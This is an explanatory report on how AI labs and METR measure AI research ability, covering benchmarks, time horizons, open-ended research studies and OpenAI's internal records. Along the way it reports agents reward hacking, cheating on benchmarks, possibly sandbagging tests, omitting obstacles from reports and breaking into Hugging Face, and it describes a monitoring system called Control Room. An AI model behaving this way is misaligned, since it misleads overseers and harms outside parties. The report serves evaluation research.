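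| PostTrainBench Lite | Train an existing language model further | How much the model improves at a given task within a fixed budget |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model from the data of a machine-learning competition | How its predictions on unseen examples rank against reference solutions |

OpenAI calls the first two tests "Initial Stage" and the other three "Secondary Stage".

Debugging is the closest of the five to research judgement, because the model has to work out what a result shows. The experiments come from inside OpenAI, so the explanations for their failures are unlikely to be in the training data. Chan, Winter and colleagues reported that GPT-6 still failed some of these tasks. Because the model is told at the start that the experiment failed, the test leaves out a difficult thing researchers often have to do, which is notice that an apparently successful experiment has gone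 wrong.

KernelGen is closer to pure engineering. A kernel is an improvement only if it is both correct and fast. OpenAI's own chip is a sensible choice because few people outside the company have published code for it, so a model has little to copy. But the test compares the model's kernel with a reference program, and a model can beat that program without beating the best kernel engineers.

Mowshowitz calls the latest NanoGPT score a huge jump and sees it as an example of how quickly AI can go from barely helping with a task to helping a lot. He thinks the five tests don't give a full picture but are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the models.

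The public version of the fourth test, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), gives an agent ten hours and one graphics chip to improve a small model that has had only its basic training. The best agent's models scored 23% on average, compared with 51% for versions of the same models that their original developers had trained to follow instructions. On one narrow test, an agent's model scored 89% and the developers' version scored 67%. The comparison is unequal because the developers had far more time and computing power and wanted their models to be good at many things.

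The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also demonstrated GPT-5.6 Sol further training a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, after a researcher gave it a rather loose prompt. The instructions did cover the training settings, the choice of chips, and how to launch and check the run. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. The demonstration suggests that the model can complete a complicated procedure, but OpenAI's staff had already decided what the procedure should achieve.

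The original *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, where people had competed to build the most accurate models, so AI agents could be compared with many human competitors. The best agent at the time scored well enough for at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions. The competitions supply the data and specify exactly what to predict, but in practice, gathering data and deciding what to predict can be much of the work.

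### What "High" means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model "High" if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", requires fully automated AI R&D. Signs of this would be a superhuman research agent or several months in which AI made OpenAI's progress five times as fast as in 2024.

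So a model can reach "High" as a powerful assistant while people still direct all the research. It also does not need to outperform people, because a research engineer slightly worse than the existing staff would still be a valuable assistant, especially if every researcher had one.

None of the five tests measures this effect directly. They measure only whether the model can do certain kinds of tasks, so someone at OpenAI has to judge how much that ability would help a researcher. A company could measure the effect by giving some teams the model and withholding it from others.

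OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models below the "High" threshold, although The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16 points above GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's suite of research tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold only four months later.

General coding ability probably does not explain why Astra met the threshold and Sol did not. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from the company Cognition, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz notes that the two are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, though they differ substantially on several other measures. The research tasks seem more likely to explain the difference. A threshold can also put two fairly similar models in different categories.

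The cheaper model could still speed up research more. If five copies of Sol cost as much as one of Astra, and the work consists of many separate coding tasks, a laboratory might get more done with Sol. Rating each model on its own does not account for this.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI took extra precautions before using Astra more widely inside the company. It studied the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system, Control Room, that can monitor and stop the models' work. OpenAI also found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This could be a serious fault in research. If an agent's memo recommends a new training method but omits that two of the five runs crashed, the researcher may approve a method that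 does not work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Each test above scores systems on a particular kind of task. METR's time horizon combines results from many tasks into a single number that people can compare across years. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

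1. It collects tasks with clear results, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take many hours. The version from January 2026, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, including those from RE-Bench.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and times their successful attempts. For some tasks without enough human attempts, it estimates the time.
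3. It runs the AI system on each task several times and records how often it succeeds.
4. It fits a curve to the results. Success usually becomes less likely as the human time increases.
5. It finds the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has the form

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50% time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls. Take a system with a horizon of two hours and *b* equal to 1. It succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only half an hour, and someone who needs reliable work should pay more attention to that figure.

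| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values are from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The values in the middle of the table are therefore slightly too high, but the correction is small compared with the overall rise. In the January table, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

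A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and the system may finish them much sooner. It also doesn't mean that the system can do half of everything that takes an employee 12 hours, because METR's human testers were skilled but usually new to the code they worked on. When METR compared outside contractors with the people who maintained its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. On that evidence, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might take an experienced colleague between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours.

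### Why the latest horizons are unreliable

METR says its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The suite has few tasks that long, so a few results heavily affect the curve's position. For example, if a system succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and the suite contains almost nothing longer, the formula gives a horizon of 32 hours when *b* is 1. At a 90% success rate, which could mean passing one more task out of ten, the horizon becomes 72 hours.

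The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's first estimate was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. This result shows that the model can handle long tasks, but it is weak evidence of how much better the model is than its predecessor.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. To time ten people on a task that takes a month, METR would have to pay for ten months of skilled work, and some of the ten would probably fail. By the time they had finished, AI companies might have released models that could do the task.

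### What to do about cheating

Agents sometimes get a high score without doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR describes how OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to write a fast kernel but instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and interfered with the program's timing. METR detected cheating in about 30% of o3's attempts at RE-Bench tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at another large set of METR tasks. On the public benchmark PostTrainBench, some agents trained their models on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model instead of training one.

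The testers then have to decide how to count such attempts. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much that decision can matter.

| How METR counts attempts that involve cheating | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- |
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at long tasks, completes 40 honestly, fails at 40 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 40% if the testers count cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those 20 attempts (40 of the remaining 80), and 60% if they count cheating as success. Near the end of METR's range, small changes in the success rate move the curve a long way, so these scoring choices can produce very different horizons.

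Each of the three methods has a flaw. An agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Discarding the attempt works only if the agent cheats about equally often on tasks it could and could not do, but it may cheat mostly when it is stuck. Counting the attempt as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. For anyone using the agent for research, the lowest figure is probably the best guide, because a fake result is at least as bad as no result.

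METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 23 times the lowest, a gap of over four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the pace METR reported in January. None of the three figures alone is good evidence that AI progress has suddenly slowed down or sped up.

### How a good score can mislead

A test stops being useful when the best systems get nearly everything right, which testers call saturation. The remaining errors may then reflect noise in the scoring more than any lack of ability. OpenAI thinks its medical test HealthBench is approaching saturation little more than a year after its release. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability.

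Companies respond by changing the tests, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. In December 2025 OpenAI assessed self-improvement in GPT-5.2 with four tests: OpenAI PRs (proposed changes to a program's code), MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA. Only MLE-Bench has a clear successor among the five tests of November 2026, and it is a revised version, so the old and new scores aren't directly comparable.

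Faulty tasks are another problem. SWE-bench, a popular test introduced in 2023, gives a model real bugs to fix in public software and runs automatic checks on each repair. In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 software developers to examine 1,699 of the test's problems. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the company reports that it discarded 68% of them, mostly because the description was too vague or the checks could reject a correct repair. Such faults make a model look worse than it is, while checks that are too loose make it look better by letting bad repairs through.

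Models can also do well because they have seen the answers. The bugs in SWE-bench and their fixes are public, so both may be in a model's training data. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested this by giving models only the description of a bug, without access to the software, and asking which file contained it. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench problems, but at most 53% for software outside the benchmark. The difference suggests that they partly remembered the benchmark. Private tests such as Internal Research Debugging largely avoid this problem, but outsiders cannot inspect their tasks for faults or repeat the measurement.

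Low scores can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz suspects that it held back on some biological tests, because OpenAI's results showed little progress while one outside evaluator found large improvements. Other outside results were mixed. A company should still rule out sandbagging before relying on a low score to show that a model cannot automate research.

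A model's score also depends on its harness. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses. A fair comparison in AI engineering should give the model the best tools a laboratory would use, and give human engineers their usual tools. Those tools now include AI, so it may be most relevant to compare a new model with an engineer who uses last year's model.

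A model with a higher average score can still be worse at some kinds of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, so a laboratory that chose Astra for its higher overall score could get the weaker model for that work.

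The hardest problem to fix is that testers choose tasks they can score. All five of OpenAI's tests start after someone has decided what is worth doing, and four are scored by a number that the model can try to improve. OpenAI estimated in October that agents completed only 46% of the research tasks that its staff actually delegate and that would take a person two to four hours. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a similar warning from the organisers of ARC-AGI-3, who say that its closed puzzle environments do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

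## Tests on open-ended research

Much AI research begins with a question, such as "Can we separate a model's personality into traits and adjust them one at a time?", before anyone has set a goal that a program can score. Answering such a question takes research judgement, which is hard for a program to score because two good researchers might answer in quite different ways, and a bad answer can look much like a good one.

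Open-ended research is harder to grade, and its mistakes are harder to catch. One example is alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss.

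Researchers have tried to get around the problem in three ways. They have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, asked experts to grade an AI's attempt at a question the experts had already answered, and chosen open problems where a hidden measurement shows how well a solution works. The results seem to conflict at first.

### Sending AI-written papers to reviewers

The best-known AI-written paper comes from The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes them up. Its makers submitted three of its papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. The reviewers scored one above the threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and a similar one. Another company, Intology,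 reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference on language research, although people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers.

Acceptance is weak evidence of good research, because reviewers are inconsistent. NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A workshop is also much easier to get into than a main conference.

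A developer who can produce papers cheaply can take advantage of this inconsistency. Suppose a mediocre paper has a 20% chance of acceptance and a system writes ten. The chance that reviewers accept at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%, and the developer need not mention the rejected ones. The AI Scientist-v2 does disclose that three papers were submitted and one was accepted, but the developers had picked those three as the most promising of the system's outputs, so one in three is not the system's success rate.

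Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, avoided that selection by reporting five consecutive runs, whatever their results. He gave a coding agent running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol a set of instructions, a laptop and 12 working hours to write a paper. The agent proposed at least 15 questions, got criticism of its top five from another model, chose one and did the study. A different model then reran the analysis and reviewed the draft, and the agent revised it. Fujimura developed the system over 13 earlier runs and froze it before the five he reported.

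All five produced a complete paper without research advice from people. Two AI models then reviewed each final paper twice. Gemini 4 Argon gave an average score of 5.4 out of 10 and rated all five papers good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder gave an average of 4.1. Neither rated any paper clearly good enough for a top conference, and both scored the papers much higher for correctness than for novelty.

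If Fujimura had published only the paper that Gemini rated highest, with Gemini's reviews, readers would have seen two scores of 6 and two recommendations for minor revision. Muse Wonder gave the same paper a 4 both times and once recommended rejecting it. The complete record also includes two papers with negative or null main results. The abstract in the first draft of one reported an improvement, even though scrambled data produced changes just as large. This is the kind of error that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. The reviewing model, which had access to the code and data as well as the paper, found it, and the agent withdrew the claim.

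The development runs show another human choice that readers might not see in a finished paper. The agent chose its own question, but a sentence written by a person largely determined what kind of question it would be. When the instructions set the field as computer science, the agent chose topics such as caches and document retrieval. After Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of the agent's next 15 candidate questions were about those. Other instructions changed too, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

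Fujimura's results are good evidence that an agent can formulate a question and finish a study, but weak evidence that it can do AI research as well as people. None of the five papers is about AI, and no human expert graded them in the study. Fujimura also disclosed that he decided to count a pilot run after seeing three later results.

### Asking people who already know the question well

Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to review the agent's answer as a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't have read the answer during training or find it online. The reviewers have spent months on the same question, so they know far more about it than ordinary reviewers would.

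The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One, from a team that included the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether researchers can break a language model's personas into separate traits and control them by changing the numbers inside the model. The other, from a team that included the University of Toronto, is about building a detector that warns when a model for tables of data, such as medical records, has become less accurate on new data. The detector has to work without access to the right answers, and it should ignore harmless changes in the data.

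For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on calls to the model. It also had web access, graphics chips for experiments and several AI reviewing tools. The staff fixed a software bug and asked for clearer writing at the end, but gave no help with the research.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, so the agents did better than expected. The researchers nevertheless rejected both papers.

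| Criterion | Personas | Detector | Highest possible score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Clarity | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Significance | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Originality | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Overall | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) | 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Both graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The personas agent showed that a model could pick up the *style* of a badly behaved model without starting to behave badly, a result its grader found interesting. The agents went wrong mainly after their first experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring faults.

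One was poor judgement about what a publishable result needs. The personas agent hand-picked five traits, including "cheerful" and "formal", and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. But a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the grader doubted that the word counts measured real control over the trait.

The agents also showed little creativity in responding to criticism. Each agent could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when the work needed a better experiment or a new idea. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses became less interesting as it discarded earlier ones.

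They were also bad at backtracking. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of returning to the search for a detector that used the model's internal workings, it wrote a paper arguing that such a detector could not work. Viet Nguyen, the grader, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy, because six failures do not prove that every other method would fail.

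The agents also used their time and money poorly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though they could check the balance and their own reviewer was still rejecting their papers.

Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. This is less serious than a bad experiment and probably easier to fix, but an agent may also forget instructions about how to run the study.

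### How much two rejections show

The agents' software might have caused the poor results, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own coding tool, Codex. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or between places, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes. But again the agent's experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. Kirgis and colleagues report no score for this attempt from the researchers who wrote the paper.

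The repeat makes faulty software a less likely explanation, but two questions are a tiny sample of AI research. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper, but a paper could do that and still answer the question. Both graders are co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclose this and published the reviews so that others can check them.

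The study also has no strict human baseline, because the original researchers worked for months and used far more computing power. A test of whether the agents were worse than people would have to give other experts the same questions and the same six days, and some of those experts might fail too. More time probably wouldn't have helped these agents, though, since they did not use the time they had.

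Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fujimura's agent used a newer model than theirs, but his study didn't repeat their test, because the agent chose easier questions for itself and other AI models graded the answers. Still, his reviewers had similar criticisms. They found the work mostly correct, but not very new or general.

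### Open problems with a hidden score

AI agents have done much better on open problems where the quality of an answer can be measured. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People may face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

They measured success by the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak model judges 60% of cases correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on the true answers. The gap is 20 points. A method that gets the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's judgements recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

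Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for another five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour for each agent. In the invented example, the researchers' method would bring the strong model to 64.6% and Claude's would bring it to 79.4%.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in 112. The people tuned published methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited solutions and see each score, which makes it easier to find a method that suits that particular test.

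Some of the agents exploited this by changing a single answer, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On a programming task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had tried to make the tests hard to cheat, but none of them had predicted these tricks.

The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and programming data. Another method worked on the mathematics but failed on the programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they set up the trial badly. Still, a discovery on a small model may do little for the models that companies sell.

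### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study covered more problems and included a larger human comparison. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and making claims that a source doesn't support. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, got the model's scores on several tests and tried again. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that made the small model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

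For all ten failures, the agents found methods that also improved the model's score on a test they had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to satisfy the original tests.

The 28 human researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven failures, which the study's staff then carried out. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

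The people, however, never saw a result and so could not improve their methods. Claude's figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which also makes it somewhat too high, because the top result of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. A second attempt was especially valuable because a method scored zero overall unless it improved the result on every test. An agent could see which test its method had failed and fix the problem, but a person whose otherwise good idea had the same fault scored zero with no chance to correct it.

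Anthropic therefore says that the result is less a direct comparison than evidence for a division of labour, in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. The same caution applies to its most striking chart, which shows Claude closing 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, against 20% for human researchers. The human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one, so at least one person's idea must have closed well over half the gap.

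In another of the study's experiments, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. This is a fairer test of whether people are needed to set the direction, because both groups could keep improving their methods. But all the agents had read the published literature, which contains plenty of human ideas, and people had already chosen the problem and built the tests.

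In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. A weaker system can therefore do useful work on a stronger one, as recursive self-improvement requires. But this work improved the stronger model's behavior rather than its capabilities, and the scores cover only ten known failures.

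### Predicting which idea will work

Agents can try 150 methods when each takes half an hour to test. If each test takes a month and a large share of a company's computers, someone has to choose which methods to try, and that choice is a central part of research judgement.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using a setup much like the invented example with training-data filters. They gave language models two competing ideas from a published paper, without the results, and asked which had worked better. Ordinary models did no better than guessing. After GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given access to older papers, it chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

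The researchers recruited 25 experts in language processing for a comparison on 45 of the harder pairs. Five experts judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system beat the majority by seven pairs but the best experts by only two. A person tossing a coin would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, whereas a researcher deciding how to spend a month would read more and perhaps run a small experiment first. The result is therefore good evidence that people are bad at quick predictions, but weaker evidence that AI is better than people at careful ones.

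Wen, Si and colleagues found that the model's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They checked this because authors usually publish methods that beat older ones, so the model might have learned to recognise the newer method. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, some of which AI had generated. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on similar pairs. It chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training, but they report no human score.

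These systems choose between two ideas that someone has already described, for a goal someone has set. They would have helped the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study only if the agents had kept coming up with ideas worth choosing between.

### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 4.8 beat 28 researchers' proposals in Chen and colleagues' study, but it also wrote the two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The difference in results therefore can't come from the model alone. The tasks differed in how the agents learned whether they were succeeding and in which decisions people had already made for them.

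| Study | Who chose the question | How the work was judged | Who selected the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | AI, within a field set by people | Conference reviewers | People |
| Fujimura | AI, within an area set by people | AI reviewers | Nobody, since every run counted |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | Authors of the original papers | The agent, which submitted one paper |
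| Wen, Qiu and colleagues | People | A hidden measurement | The highest score |
| Chen and colleagues | People | Several hidden measurements | The highest scores |

How progress is measured seems to matter most. People chose the question in both Anthropic studies and in Kirgis and colleagues' study, so that choice alone cannot explain why the results were so different. An agent that gets a score after every attempt can see which methods have failed, and can still succeed after many bad ideas. When Kirgis and colleagues' agents had only written criticism, they had to work out which complaint was fatal and what to do about it, and they did that badly.

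Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that trying enough different ideas might replace some of the judgement people think research needs. Their results support this where experiments are quick and cheap. But someone still has to find a measurement that agents can't cheat and that reflects what people want, and they describe this as the new bottleneck. Chen and colleagues expect some alignment failures to appear only when an AI system works for days, so each attempted fix would take much longer to test.

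Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could reply that companies can make much of their research measurable and that AI may learn to predict the rest, while a sceptic could say that choosing what to measure is the research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended questions like theirs and how much comes from improving scores on existing metrics.

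## What the laboratories' own records show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published some figures on the work AI agents do inside their companies. These figures are more relevant than most tests because they cover real projects, where nobody chose the tasks for being easy to score. But each company compiled its own figures, and outsiders can check very little.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has published the most detail. In its first report, in September 2026, it said its "automated research intern" could, under human direction, do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had set a deadline for the intern and another, March 2028, for an automated AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

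OpenAI met the first deadline by its own measurements, but its definition is easy to satisfy because it sets no success rate and the phrase "under human direction" allows a lot of help. Over the six months before the report, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in more than half of even the successful ones.

In November, OpenAI followed with *The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often agents finish tasks on their own.

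| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

So the AI intern can sometimes do several days' work when a person guides it, but it fails at most one-day tasks on its own. Even so, the improvement is large. By October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long.

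### How OpenAI estimates success

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each task as a success or a failure. It counted only tasks for which it could find evidence of the outcome. It also estimated how long each task would have taken a person, instead of timing people as METR usually does.

Leaving out uncertain cases can bias the reported success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, with 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 that nobody can classify. Excluding those 20 gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. If researchers tend to abandon bad work without comment, most of the unclear cases will be failures and the true rate will be nearer 40%.

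According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the September and November success rates aren't directly comparable.

A harder problem is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's own warning that this may explain part of the improvement. The effect could be large. In an invented example, agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and never improve. In March, researchers give them 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, and 24 succeed. By October, the researchers have learned what agents are good at and delegate 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. About 46 succeed, so the success rate has nearly doubled.

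The doubling could instead understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI found in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work, and the tasks within each length band may also have become harder. OpenAI could check by saving a few hundred real tasks and giving them to each new model.

### Hours or minutes

Naam concludes from the same data that the systems are much weaker. He calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. His figure for OpenAI already allows for failures that were not the agents' fault, such as those caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. He also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete at the 80% rate grew far more slowly between June and October than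 popular forecasts implied.

These minutes are compatible with OpenAI's 46% on tasks that take hours. METR's time-horizon formula roughly explains why. If three and six hours represent the two groups of tasks, OpenAI's rates imply the following horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% time horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

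Two data points cannot determine a curve precisely, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But the pattern would explain the disagreement. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Some failures probably have little to do with length. For example, if one request in ten is too vague for anyone to carry out, a better model will still fail or have to ask for clarification.

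Naam also compares these records with benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths that people predict from test scores and METR's horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He concludes that the benchmarks badly mislead people about real work. That is partly right, but METR mostly times people who are new to the code, and in its own comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to staff who know the code, that difference alone would shrink the 33-fold gap to about two- to seven-fold.

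For someone running a laboratory, the better figure depends on how long the agent's work takes to check. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if a researcher can see within minutes whether it has succeeded, but even an 80% success rate may be too low if checking takes as long as doing the task.

### Which tasks agents do best

OpenAI's results vary greatly by type of task. OpenAI gives rates for three types, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives two more. The types are listed below from least to most impressive, based on a judgement of how each would look to an outsider.

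| Task | Why it ranks here | Unaided success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring a training run | A new employee could learn to watch for signs of trouble | 79% |
| Launching a training run | It mostly means following a procedure, though with many settings | 35% |
| Answering technical questions | It takes broad knowledge of the company's tools | 72% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | It takes an experienced engineer | 25% |
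| Building environments in which models train or take tests | Someone has to decide what counts as success and prevent cheating | 29% |

Success follows this order fairly well, with only two neighbouring pairs reversed. The big exception is launching a training run. Someone who had picked it as the least impressive task that AI could not do reliably might have wrongly concluded that agents could not answer technical questions either.

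It isn't obvious why launching is so much harder than monitoring. Perhaps one wrong setting ruins a launch, whereas an agent that misreads a chart can look again. Permissions might also matter, since an agent that isn't allowed to start an expensive run by itself can't succeed without help. OpenAI restricted its training systems in July after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

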